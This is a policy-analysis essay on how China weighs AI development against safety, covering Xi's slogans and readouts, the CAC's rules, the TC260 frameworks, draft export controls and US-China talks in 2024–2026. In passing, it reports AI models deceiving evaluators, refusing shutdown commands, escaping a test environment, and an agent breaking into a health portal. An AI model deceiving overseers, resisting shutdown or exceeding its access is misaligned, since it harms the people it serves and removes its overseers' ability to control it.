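Xi's formula, "coordinate development and security" (统筹发展和安全), ranks neither above the other. *China's Strategy for Global AI Governance* (Qiao-Franco and van Beek, 2025) quotes a fuller version from his speech to the World Internet Conference in 2015: "Security is the guarantee of development, and development is the purpose of security" (安全是发展的保障，发展是安全的目的). This version slightly favors development, because development is the goal and security is the means. But development also depends on security, so officials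 cannot simply trade security away for growth. *Balancing AI Innovation and Security in China* (Yao, 2025) presents the Chinese approach as giving the two equal weight (发展与安全并重).

Another of Xi's sentences is closer to Zhou's slogan. At the first meeting of his National Security Commission in April 2014, Xi called development "the foundation of security" and security "the condition for development" (发展是安全的基础，安全是发展的条件). This implies that a country that fails to develop has a security problem, though Zhou's slogan goes further by calling that failure the greatest security problem.

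That step is easier in Chinese than in English. As Qiao-Franco and van Beek explain, the word *anquan* (安全) covers both "safety" and "security". It can describe a chatbot that doesn't give dangerous advice or a country that can defend itself. Deng compared growth with stability, whereas Zhou compared two dangers that Chinese speakers can describe with the same word, and said that backwardness was the greater one. Someone who uses the slogan can therefore agree that *anquan* comes first and still oppose a safety rule.

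A regulator might want a company to test a new model for three months before releasing it. If the company objects by quoting Deng, it is arguing that the delay would reduce growth, and the regulator can answer that safety is worth the lost growth. Quoting Zhou instead means arguing that the delay would make China less safe. The regulator must then show that the tests would prevent more danger than the delay would create, which is much harder.

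Anyone convinced by evidence that uncontrollable AI is a greater danger than backwardness would have to favour caution by the slogan's own reasoning. The slogan's main weakness is that it compares development with no development at all, when most real decisions are about somewhat faster or slower development, such as whether to spend three months testing a model.

The two versions of the slogan also have different implications for cooperation, because "not developing" is about growth at home and "falling behind" is about advantage. Someone who believed only the second version could accept an equal slowdown by China and the United States if China could verify that the Americans were complying. The second version is thus compatible with the mutual-limits claim but not with the priority claim. Zhou may have had both concerns in mind. In a newspaper article from the same week, *2025 a crucial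 year for AI applications*, Zhou (2025) wrote about making industry more efficient and how to "stay ahead in the global AI competition".

### The April 2025 readout

Xi's own words are better evidence of how he ranks development and safety. The readout of the Politburo's April 2025 study session is especially useful because it covers both. According to ChinaTalk, leaders usually use these sessions to broadcast views they have already formed. Party staff may spend months preparing the lecture, with as many as three rehearsals. The order and wording of the readout are therefore probably deliberate.

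The official topic was "strengthening the development and supervision" of AI, but the headline is mostly about development. Its three commands are to be self-reliant, concentrate on applications, and push AI's "orderly development". Only the word "orderly" hints at risk. Xi's remarks follow in six paragraphs, or about 580 words in CSET's English translation.

| Order | Subject | Approximate words | Main instructions |
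|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Overview | 120 | Redouble efforts, advance innovation, improve supervision, "grasp the initiative" |
| 2 | Research, chips and software | 90 | Strengthen basic research, master core technologies |
| 3 | Industry, computing power and data | 100 | Bring AI into industry, build computing infrastructure |
| 4 | Policy support and talent | 115 | Use tax, procurement and other policies, expand AI education |
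| 5 | Risk | 75 | Speed up laws, build monitoring and emergency response, ensure safety |
| 6 | International cooperation | 70 | Help developing countries, form global standards |

The three paragraphs about building up AI come before the paragraph on risk and take up more than half of the text, while the risk paragraph takes up about an eighth. One sentence uses "unprecedented" twice, first for the opportunity AI offers and then for its "risks and challenges".

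The verbs differ less between development and safety. Xi uses "we must" for risk just as he does for research and industry, and he wants officials to "speed up" both scientific breakthroughs and the writing of laws. So in the paragraph on risk he is giving instructions, not only expressing concern. But in the readout he does not tell officials to delay, restrict or stop anything. He also does not say what they should do if a safety law would slow a breakthrough, and a ranking matters most when the two aims conflict.

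In the readout's paragraph on chips, "autonomously controllable" (自主可控) hardware and software means technology that does not depend on foreigners. Counting it as a safety measure would make the readout look more cautious than it is.

Specialists disagreed about how much the risk paragraph mattered, partly because they compared it with different things. In DigiChina's *Forum* on the session, Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety group, pointed out that Chinese leaders had never before called AI's risks "unprecedented" and that documents at this level often deal with safety in a sentence or two. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment considered the paragraph Xi's most direct acknowledgment of AI safety concerns up to then. Helen Toner of CSET was more struck by how little had changed. The readout did not mention large language models, agents or AGI, although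 all three had become central to the American debate. Qiao-Franco and van Beek show that Xi had already asked at the 2018 session for AI to be "safe, reliable and controllable".

Both readings are right, because Xi said more about risk than he had before, but still much less than he said about development. This explains how a readout that showed little alarm could encourage people who work on AI safety.

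Paul Triolo of the Asia Society, in the same forum, saw reasoning close to Zhou's slogan behind the paragraph on chips. He read Xi's call to master core technologies as a response to "what the Chinese leadership likely sees as an existential threat from falling behind". Xi did not use those words, but Triolo's inference fits Xi's instructions to "face disparities head-on" and "win superiority", and his view that development is the foundation of security. China's leaders may well share the slogan's reasoning even if none of them has used the slogan.

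Xi placed risk slightly higher in his July 2026 speech in Shanghai, where it was the second of four recommendations, after openness and innovation. The comparison with the April 2025 readout is imperfect because that text summarizes a speech to the Politburo, while in Shanghai Xi was addressing foreign governments and had less reason to discuss Chinese chips and tax policy. In both texts, he put innovation first and described precautions to accompany development, without asking anyone to slow down.

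### Texts that put safety first

Some Chinese texts rank safety above speed. The clearest is an interview with Yi Zeng, the Chinese Academy of Sciences researcher who warned the Security Council about human extinction. China Daily published excerpts from his conversation with Peng Fei, a People's Daily commentator, in *Superintelligence development* (2026), under a headline that ended "Better slow than sorry". Zeng argued that "safety must be the first priority" in developing superintelligence, which he defined as AI that surpasses people in every respect. He added that developers should not lower safety guardrails out of concern that the guardrails might weaken a model's capabilities.

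He was worried about loss of control in the strict sense. He said a superintelligent system would be so capable that a small mismatch between its goals and human values could become catastrophic. Developers now train models partly by having people rate their answers, and he expected that method to fail with superintelligence. He therefore thought it "better to slow down a bit" than to risk irreversible harm.

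Zeng's interview shows that state media will publish an argument for slowing down, and that its author can present the argument as consistent with Party policy. Zeng praised China for coordinating development and safety, which is Xi's formula. The interview is much weaker evidence that the leaders agree with him, because Zeng is a scientist and the newspaper noted that his views were not necessarily its own. He was also discussing superintelligence, not the chatbots and industrial software that Xi wants to spread through the economy. Like Gao, a leader could want those to spread quickly and still want great caution about superintelligence.

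Other Chinese texts defend safety as a way to help development. *Avoiding catastrophic risks for healthy development of AI* (2023), from ai-ethics-and-governance.institute, argues that controlling AI's risks is meant "to ensure steady and healthy development", not to hinder it. It interprets even the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments this way. Zhou, by contrast, defended development as a form of security. The essay's argument may be tactically useful in a system that puts development first, but it makes it harder to defend a safety measure that would clearly reduce growth.

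The Party does seem to put safety first, though, when the danger is political. Creemers concluded from the four documents he and Arcesati examined that "a first priority is risk management", particularly where AI threatens the regime through undesirable content. In his reading, Chinese officials regard the burden this places on companies as a normal part of doing business, so political security can outrank an AI company's growth. Creemers also thought China had to catch up in advanced technology to protect its autonomy and national security. In his account, the Party's security concerns are therefore a reason for both more control and more development.

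### The audience for a slogan

A slogan may reveal more about whom the speaker is arguing against than about the speaker's full list of priorities. Zhou's demand for flexible regulation suggests that he was mainly addressing Chinese regulators. If so, his slogan is evidence that he thought they might be too strict, since he would have little reason to warn them against sacrificing development if they already put it above everything else.

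A year earlier, in March 2024, Zhou had emphasized the dangers of AI. He described its security problems as significant dangers and planned to propose that the state regulate AI security, according to the interview in 360's *《中国日报》等刊发全国政协委员周鸿祎两会采访* (2024). In March 2025 he still called large models a "double-edged sword" in an interview with Global Times. His company sells protection against some of the dangers he described, so he could gain both from the spread of AI and from rules that required customers to buy security for it.

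Officials adjust their emphasis too. In September 2018, then-Premier Li Keqiang told a business gathering that the government wanted to avoid "imposing a regulatory straitjacket right away" on emerging industries. Six weeks later, Xi asked the Politburo for more work to prevent AI's potential risks. The two statements are compatible, but either one alone would give a one-sided picture of Chinese policy.

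Deng's sayings show that a single line is weak evidence of a leader's priorities. In 1989 he told President George H. W. Bush that China's overriding need was stability, and in 1992 he called development the hard truth. As far as anyone can tell, he meant both, though they rank the two goals in opposite order. Between the two, his worry had shifted from unrest to stalled reform.

Xi's formula has changed less than China's AI policy. He called security the guarantee of development in 2015. Qiao-Franco and van Beek find that from 2015 to 2018 Chinese policy mostly promoted AI, with little attention to managing its risks, and that it became more cautious from 2019. Officials could have quoted Xi's remark in support of either approach.

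## What has Beijing given up at home for AI safety?

Rules for companies are better evidence than slogans of what China's leaders would sacrifice, because somebody has to bear the cost of obeying them. A strict rule can be a *costly signal*, an act with enough drawbacks for a government that it would be unlikely to take it unless it meant what it said. But a rule supports the claim that Beijing would give up advantage to prevent uncontrollable AI only if it binds companies, weakens China's position relative to the United States, and addresses loss of control rather than, say, political satire. China's main measures since 2023 compare as follows.

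| Measure | Does it bind? | Who bears the cost | Main target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI measures (2023) | Yes | AI companies | Content |
| Labelling rules (2025) | Yes | Service providers | Deceptive content |
| AI Safety Governance Framework (2024–2026) | No | Companies that follow it | A wide range of risks, including loss of control |
| Opinions on AI agents (May 2026) | Policy guidance | Agent developers, if binding rules follow | Use and growth of agents |
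| Draft export controls on AI (October 2026) | So far, only a duty to register exports | AI companies that sell or share technology abroad | Leakage of technology, and misuse |

The binding rules are mostly about content, and the document that deals most directly with loss of control is voluntary.

### From a strict draft to a softer rule

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, wrote its early AI rules to protect the Party's hold on public opinion. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes a March 2022 regulation that required recommendation algorithms to promote "positive energy" and socialist values. A January 2023 regulation required labels on AI-generated content and real-name registration for deepfake services.

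The CAC took the same approach to chatbots. In April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, it published a draft regulation that would have required developers to ensure the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of all their training data and outputs. No developer could have met that standard. Chinese scholars held roundtables and published suggestions for softening the text, while Baidu, which had just released a limited version of its own chatbot, quietly lobbied for similar changes.

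The final version, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, came out in July 2023 and included many of the scholars' suggestions. TC260 then wrote detailed standards that were still burdensome but made it clearer how companies could comply. Zhang Linghan, a leading Chinese scholar of AI law, used a version of the slogan "not developing is the greatest insecurity" as the title of an analysis of the period. Singer and Sheehan say the slogan is common in Party circles.

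The measures do burden companies. They must file their services with the regulator, and CAC teams audit their chatbots, with a strong focus on answers to politically sensitive questions. Many companies have gone ahead anyway, filing 238 generative AI services in 2024, up from 64 in 2023. These audits can catch a chatbot that discusses Tiananmen too freely, but they would probably miss a model that gave approved answers while concealing that it would resist being shut down.

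The CAC's softening of the draft matters more for the claim about priorities than the burden of the final rule does. The draft could have held Chinese companies back when they were already behind American ones, and the CAC gave way to lobbying. This is only limited evidence of how Beijing would handle loss of control, because the CAC gave up a content standard that was impossible to meet. It might have kept a workable rule against a more serious danger.

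Beijing also put off a comprehensive national AI law, which officials and scholars had begun to discuss before ChatGPT, and instead amended its existing rules piece by piece. In July 2024 a major Party meeting, the Third Plenum, called for a system to supervise AI safety. There were no clear signs of a government-linked safety institution until the China AI Safety and Development Association launched in early 2025. Sixteen Chinese companies had made safety commitments shortly before the launch, but these were voluntary.

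Xi was still asking for new AI laws in July 2026. Xiaomeng Lu wrote in the DigiChina forum on Xi's speech that China was concentrating on the safety of applications and imposing only "modest requirements" on the underlying models. A tendency to escape human control would arise in those models, so the partnership argument depends on China regulating them strictly, but its binding rules were lightest there.

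### What the Party paid for control of technology companies

Singer and Sheehan see the softer rules of 2023 as part of a cycle. In their account, China's leaders use technology to drive growth and give companies more freedom when they feel technologically vulnerable, and tighten control when they feel strong.

The first period in this account runs from 2017 to early 2020, when China had few rules on AI. The country had announced that it would lead the world in AI by 2030, and investment surged. Chinese startups' share of the world's AI equity funding rose from 11% in 2016 to 48% in 2017. By 2020 Chinese companies dominated the facial recognition market, and many in the Party believed the country had caught up with the United States in important areas of AI, or even overtaken it. A period of much stricter control followed.

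The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 ended that confidence. The economy was also in trouble, with growth of 3.1% that year and youth unemployment of 21.3% by June 2023, and new American export controls threatened the supply of advanced chips. Regulators responded by loosening their controls. The success of the Chinese developer DeepSeek in early 2025 restored confidence, but growth did not recover. For the first time, confidence favored tighter regulation while the weak economy favored looser regulation.

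The cycle fits the generative AI measures well, but it is based on only a few changes of direction. Confidence and growth rose and fell together until 2025, so we can't tell from the earlier changes which mattered more. Singer and Sheehan also suggest that officials may have loosened controls because they decided chatbots threatened the Party less than they had feared, since a chatbot's forbidden answer reaches one user while a social media post can reach millions.

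The strict period, from 2020 to late 2022, is the best test of whether the Party will accept economic losses in exchange for control. Regulators halted the share listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, at the last minute. They fined Alibaba $2.8 billion for monopolistic practices and investigated the ride-hailing company Didi immediately after it listed its shares in the United States. State entities took board seats at some technology companies. The government also crushed the for-profit tutoring business, which Singer and Sheehan cite as an example of an industry worth tens of billions of dollars.

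These figures measure different kinds of loss. Alibaba's fine hurt its shareholders, but the money went to the state, so China as a whole lost little. The tutoring crackdown shut down most of an industry, destroying business that somebody else would have to replace, so it is better evidence than the fine that the Party will give up growth to get the society it wants.

But Chinese leaders did not think they were giving up their position in AI. The economy grew by 8.4% in 2021, so disruption seemed tolerable, and officials believed that strict regulation would not slow the technology much and might even direct it to more useful ends. The crackdown may have set Chinese AI back anyway, but because leaders had not expected this, it would be weak evidence of how much they would knowingly give up.

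Closing tutoring companies slowed China's economic growth without weakening its position relative to the United States, whereas stopping a Chinese laboratory from training its best model would slow growth and weaken that position. The Party also gets most of the benefit of tighter political control, but it would share the benefit of preventing a runaway AI system with the rest of the world. A government could therefore sacrifice a whole industry for political control and still refuse to delay one model for AI safety.

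The cycle gives some reason to expect such a refusal, since Beijing loosened its rules when it felt it was falling behind. But if confidence makes leaders stricter, they may accept tougher safety rules as Chinese models approach the frontier, when those rules would matter most.

### The TC260 frameworks and AI agents

Loss of control in the strict sense appears most clearly in the voluntary framework that TC260 has published each September since 2024. The first version, *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024), describes a future danger that AI will acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and try to take control from humans. This danger comes last in a long list of risks, under the heading of ethics.

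The technical remedies under the same heading are much less ambitious. TC260 asks developers to filter training data and check outputs for discrimination, and wants AI in government and other key sectors to have emergency controls. Elsewhere the committee suggests registering AI systems above some threshold of computing power and requiring protection from design to maintenance. That would be a serious rule for frontier developers if a ministry adopted it and set the threshold. The framework's principles also give priority to "the innovative development of AI".

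Concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models had grown by the second version, in September 2025, according to *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025).

TC260 released version 3.0 of the framework on September 14, 2026, the day after Chen Yixin's article appeared. The CAC guided the work, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), and research institutes and companies helped write it. OhmyNews's *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고* (2026), from a South Korean news site, reports that version 3.0 analyses actual cases, including ones in which models deceived their evaluators and refused commands to shut down. The specialists behind the framework evidently know about the behaviour that worries AI safety researchers abroad and are willing to discuss it in a document that the internet regulator supervised.

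They also list many other kinds of danger, including threats to ideological security, information cocoons and damage to cultural diversity. One clause classifies supply disruptions caused by foreign export controls as an inherent safety risk of AI, so a Chinese official could cite the framework to argue for more Nvidia chips as well as for better off switches.

Its most practical protections concern agents. Under an appendix, organisations should give each agent its own identity and only the permissions it needs. A person should approve high-risk operations, and when an agent is retired, the organisation should cancel its credentials and shut down any processes still running. OhmyNews compares this to managing an employee from hiring to departure. These measures would limit the damage from an agent that ignored its instructions, but they would also slow companies' work and take up staff time.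 For example, an agent that has to wait for approval before moving money is less useful to a busy accounts department.

For now, though, companies can choose not to follow version 3.0. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun presented its contents as recommendations, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). They could become stricter later, because Chinese regulators often turn frameworks like this into national standards and then into rules for particular industries. Parts of version 3.0 would also help companies, such as the proposed regulatory sandboxes, where they could try out products under supervision with some exemption from liability.

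The government's policy on agents combines promotion with supervision in a similar way. On May 8, 2026, the CAC, the state economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued opinions on the "standardized application and innovative development" of agents. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* (2026) describes this as the first time China had systematically treated agents both as something to govern in their own right and as future digital infrastructure. A government that plans to build its economy on agents has good reason to want them obedient, but also a reason to avoid rules that would slow their spread.

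### Would Beijing give up open models?

Open-weight models are a better test, because restricting them could weaken China's position. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who downloads them can run and modify the model without its developer's permission. If a published model proved dangerous, its developer could not switch off the copies. A government that greatly feared loss of control would have a strong reason to stop developers from publishing the weights of their most capable models.

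China would give up a major advantage by doing so. Its developers have won users around the world by publishing their weights, even though their models lagged about seven months behind American ones, according to The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models*. In the DigiChina forum, Kendra Schaefer called the popularity of Chinese open-source tools a once-in-a-generation chance to make the world depend on Chinese technology.

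In July 2026, Reuters reported that the commerce ministry had spent a month talking with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to AI models. According to Outlook India's *China Mulls AI Export Controls as Tech Race With US Intensifies*, which relayed the report, the limits could cover both open-weight and closed models, including unreleased ones. Officials also discussed punishing theft or leaks of AI technology under national security law and restricting who could invest in AI startups.

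Xi nevertheless repeated China's commitment to open-source AI in Shanghai that month. Schaefer wondered how long the commitment would last, because larger models cost more to train, which tempts companies to keep them closed and charge for access, and because more powerful models are more dangerous to publish. She concluded from the speech that China was not yet ready to abandon open source despite its safety concerns.

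On October 16 the commerce and science ministries resolved some of the uncertainty by publishing a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to China's list of prohibited and restricted exports. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), companies would need a licence to export the weights or private source code of a large model if it was trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, had at least two trillion parameters (roughly, weights), or ranked among the world's top ten on some measure. The largest Chinese training runs so far have used about a fifth of that many operations, and only four Chinese models since mid-2024 have reached the parameter threshold.

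The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes a narrower version, in which the size and ranking tests apply to models trained on "important data", which is data that might endanger national security, the economy or public safety if leaked. Either version could affect many future models. Alibaba said in September that it planned models of five to ten trillion parameters.

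The draft is not yet law. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a law firm's analysis of November 20, still described the additions as a proposal. Companies must already register exports of the listed technologies, but this has been a small burden so far. Within a week, DeepSeek and another developer, MiniMax, had registered, published models openly and licensed them for use abroad, according to a state media account cited in ITHome's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*.

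The commerce ministry said it wanted to keep AI under human control. Its explanation, which ITHome reprinted in *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), uses the phrase "technological loss of control" (技术失控). But the ministry used the phrase to justify the whole package of new export controls, which also covers gene therapy and solar panel manufacturing, so it could easily mean losing control over who has a technology. The ministry's example for AI in particular was hostile groups acquiring tools that write malicious code. It also offered to work with other countries on the risk of AI getting out of control, but didn't say what it meant by that.

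Scott Singer's explanation for the July talks gives more weight to safety. He told The News International that China would have to accept that some models will eventually become dangerous, as Washington did when it restricted access to Anthropic's Mythos. Washington acted because Mythos could find software vulnerabilities by itself. If Beijing shares that concern, it mainly fears what attackers could do with a Chinese model, although the same skill would also make a runaway system more dangerous.

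ChinaTalk thinks the controls on frontier models mainly protect intellectual property. Even a company that publishes its weights usually keeps its training data and code secret, and the draft covers private code. The draft would also require a licence when a foreign owner takes over controlled technology. That would prevent a repeat of the Manus case. Meta agreed to buy Manus, a Chinese agent startup that had moved to Singapore, and Beijing had the deal reversed. In recent years China has mostly used the export list for technologies in which it dominates world production, such as rare earth processing, so the additions could also give it leverage over other countries.

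The draft's details fit these explanations better than they fit fear of losing control of AI. It offers automatic licences for open-source releases, the one kind of export that nobody can take back. A model could also need a licence because it ranks among the world's ten best for safety, a condition that makes more sense for keeping valuable models in China than for containing dangerous ones. Export controls also do nothing about models inside China, where a system capable of escaping human control would be just as dangerous as it would be abroad.

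The controls may even speed up some releases. ChinaTalk points out that developers have a reason to publish large models before the rule takes effect, because technology already in the public domain would be exempt. China would give up something valuable if the final rule removed the automatic licence and made regulators test a model for dangerous behaviour before its developer could publish it, but the October draft avoids most of that sacrifice.

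### Restraint by Chinese companies

Some Chinese developers have started to limit what they release. The Business Times' *China’s top AI firms limit cyber capabilities in latest models*, a Bloomberg report from November 2026, says that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot made their recent models less able to carry out cyberattacks. Alibaba also introduced its latest flagship model without publishing the weights. Z.ai released the weights of its GLM-5.3 model in August, but only after security reviews and after warning organisations about weaknesses in their systems.

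These companies gave up some capability, and Alibaba may have given up some of the influence that comes from open release. But their precautions are mainly against misuse. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said that models would soon be good enough at hacking, and then at biology, to "do harm". The companies were also responding to official signals, since the government had just proposed banning exports of tools that could attack critical infrastructure. Alibaba could also have commercial reasons to keep its best model closed.

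In an incident closer to loss of control, Moonshot's Kimi K3 broke out of a test environment at the British government's AI Security Institute, though it did not attack other organisations. Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of a later model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which would make any future escape less dangerous. The Bloomberg report does not say that Moonshot did so because of the escape, or that Chinese regulators asked it to slow down.

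If a company or ministry postponed a frontier model because people might lose control of it, that would be much stronger evidence for the priority claim. The delays described in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) have a different cause. Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, had expected to release GLM-5.5 in November but fell behind schedule. One source said that new American limits on the use of advanced chips in overseas data centres could push the release into 2027. Someone familiar with Moonshot's operations said that its major releases, now about six months apart, could come more than a year apart if it lost all access to overseas computing.

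Chinese laboratories are reluctant to discuss dangerous behaviour in their models, so one could delay a release for safety without telling anyone. But a delay caused by a shortage of chips is not a sacrifice for safety, and Zhipu and Moonshot are looking for more computing power so they can train their next models sooner.

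## What has China offered and refused in talks with Washington?

China's talks with Washington are a better test than its domestic rules of whether it would accept mutual limits on AI, because in the talks it can ask the United States to accept the same restraint. Since 2024 the two governments have agreed on a pledge about nuclear weapons, a dialogue on AI, and a channel for telling each other about dangerous AI incidents. Throughout, China has also objected to American export controls on chips.

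### Geneva, May 2024

When President Joe Biden met Xi in Woodside, California, in November 2023, Xi and his foreign minister seemed to seriously want an emergency line for AI, according to the Los Angeles Times. Delegations from the two governments met in Geneva on May 14, 2024. Chinese state television's *世界周刊丨中美AI "拐点"？* (2026) says only that they discussed AI's risks and global governance.

Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese side dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned the conversation to export controls, which Beijing saw as another attempt to hold China back.

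Less than a year before the closed meeting with US officials, China's ambassador had warned the UN Security Council about a "runaway wild horse" and asked for a stop button. At the meeting, Chinese officials treated the same danger as theoretical, even though the US was the government best placed to act on the warning. Their response is the best evidence against the claim that China's leaders fear uncontrollable AI, at least for 2024.

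The evidence has two weaknesses. The delegates were not China's top leaders, and they may have played down a danger they took seriously, because admitting worry would weaken China's position in negotiations. American officials disagree about whether they did. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in Geneva, doubts Chinese claims of ignorance about the risks of AGI. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, is more inclined to believe the Chinese. He told the newspaper that they are "not as AGI-pilled" as Americans, meaning less convinced that AGI will transform the world, so they found loss of control "a bit abstract" and not very relevant to how AI was spreading in China.

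Sullivan also said that Chinese officials naturally see any American initiative to limit a capability "as being a trap". Even an official who greatly feared AI could suspect a trap, because the country proposing limits had the best chips and was restricting chip sales to China. The refusal to engage in Geneva could therefore have come from a lack of fear, a lack of trust or both.

### The nuclear pledge

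Six months later, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. They also said their countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly, according to Chinese state television.

The Los Angeles Times describes the pledge as keeping AI out of nuclear command and control, which is broader than the wording Chinese television gives. Command and control also includes the sensors and communications leaders use to determine whether an attack is under way. Under the Chinese television wording, an AI system could still analyse radar data and even recommend a strike, as long as a person made the decision.

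Both sides probably gave up little by making the pledge. The United States had already committed to keeping a human "in the loop" in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review. Xi had good reason to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons away from machines whatever the Americans did, because a leader who hands it over gives up one of his greatest powers. The pledge also included no way to check compliance. It shows that China will accept a shared restriction on AI in principle, but a limit on training powerful models would test that willingness much more.

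Sullivan called the pledge "a breaking of the seal" and told Trump's incoming team to continue the dialogue. He says they didn't seem particularly interested. If he is right, Washington let the talks lapse after Lima, so the long gap that followed is not evidence that China was unwilling to talk.

### Beijing, May 2026

The talks revived because of Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model known for its hacking skill. American officials told the Los Angeles Times that alarm in both capitals had led to quiet discussions about an emergency channel before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. During the visit, Trump and Xi agreed to begin a dialogue between their governments. Kevin Rudd, the head of the Asia Society, told Chinese state television that they had also agreed in principle to the emergency channel.

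Mythos gave China a reason to talk even if its leaders did not fear losing control of AI. An American company had built what officials and the industry regarded as an unprecedented cyberweapon, and Chinese developers had nothing like it. Remler said many Chinese technologists were impressed "to the point of despair". Fear of such a weapon in American hands resembles the fear Chen Yixin described that September, and it is weak evidence of how Beijing would treat a model that nobody controlled.

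Little happened over the summer. The two sides were supposed to meet at least once before Xi's visit to Washington in September. A week before the visit, Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told the Los Angeles Times that a meeting looked "entirely unlikely", and that an outcome with few guardrails probably suited both presidents "just fine".

On September 24, China's commerce ministry announced that China and the United States had held their "first dialogue on AI" during the latest round of trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the dialogue, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. By calling it the first, the ministry in effect didn't count the earlier talks in Geneva.

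Holding the dialogue within the trade talks gives it senior leadership and regular meetings. It also means that the officials discussing AI safety negotiate over tariffs and technology, which makes it easier for China to bring up export controls again.

### The charge of "fearmongering"

In mid-September, shortly before Xi's visit, the Chinese foreign ministry complained of "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" and said the American approach "will only disrupt the process of global AI governance". The Los Angeles Times presented these remarks as a defensive response to an American debate about AI safety that a researcher's warning had set off. On that reading, Beijing was dismissing people who fear uncontrollable AI.

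In Lily Kuo's account, the spokesman, Guo Jiakun, was instead answering a question about a Chinese threat to the United States.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because some of the Americans who want to slow AI down also want to keep China behind. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026) notes that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called for pacing frontier development so that safety research could catch up. Days later, Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy, said at a forum that the United States had to stay in the lead, because "you cannot do safety from second place". A Chinese official who heard both could reasonably conclude that Anthropic wanted a slowdown only if America stayed ahead.

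The ministry seems to be responding to rivalry more than to concerns about AI safety. Its charge of "vicious competition" makes more sense against someone who calls Chinese AI a threat than against someone who wants to slow down. The quoted remarks don't suggest that AI is harmless.

The ministry also wasn't refusing an offer from the US government. The calls to slow down came from companies, which can't commit their government to anything. Trump had repeatedly rejected those calls and was describing concerns about AI's dangers as a "hoax".

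### Washington, September 2026

At the White House, Xi told Trump that the two leading AI powers had a responsibility to keep the technology under human control, according to Moneycontrol's Hindi report (2026). Kelly, Mishra and Murphy of the Institute for Security and Technology note in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) lists two commitments that the summit did produce: a dialogue to exchange views on AI's risks and benefits, with another round in November, and a channel for AI incidents.

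The U.S. government calls the talks the U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue, while China's state news agency, Xinhua, calls them a dialogue on artificial intelligence, according to VOA. The White House said both leaders had agreed on the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but Xinhua did not adopt it.

The American name doesn't limit the talks to machines far cleverer than people, though it sounds as if it does. It comes from Trump's dislike of the word "artificial", which he says means fake. Days after the summit, he ordered his government to replace "AI" with "SI". The words "risks and benefits" in the Chinese account may matter more, because Chinese negotiators can use them to bring up access to technology as well as its dangers.

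The incident channel is the more concrete commitment. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, thinks a likely trigger would be an AI agent that gained unauthorized access to computers in either country. He said that for the channel to work, each government would first need a domestic system requiring companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. Kyle Chan expects them to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His Brookings colleague Melanie Sisson would include both deliberate attacks that use AI and research accidents.

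An incident in Australia shows why the domestic part matters. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent collecting medical data broke into a government health portal. OpenAI did not notice until a review in August, and told the Australian authorities by email on September 10, according to Chinese state television. A line between Washington and Canberra would have been useless for most of that time, because neither government knew there was anything to report.

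China risks very little by agreeing to the channel, but using it could be riskier. If a Chinese model shut down an American hospital, reporting it would mean admitting the failure to China's chief rival, and might reveal something about the model or Beijing's own monitoring. Triolo said the channel's survival will depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. China's first report of a failure of its own will therefore be a much better sign of its intentions than the agreement was.

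Chinese state television compared the channel to the hotline between Moscow and Washington, which opened in 1963 after the Cuban missile crisis. The comparison suggests a modest commitment, because the hotline helped the two governments avoid misunderstandings but did not require either to give up any missiles.

China may have been willing to go further than Trump in September. Trump agreed to the alert system but said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

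### What happened in November

On November 10 Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the next round of talks to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment "firmly in command". This would go beyond reporting accidents, but it would not oblige either country to hold back a model that failed its tests.

Secretary of State Marco Rubio sounded less confident the same day. He said officials had talked at a technical level and heard each other's perspectives but had nothing to announce, IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026) reports.

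It was also unclear whether the incident channel was working. Rudd had said by early October that he understood it was running, but in mid-November public statements still did not cover who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

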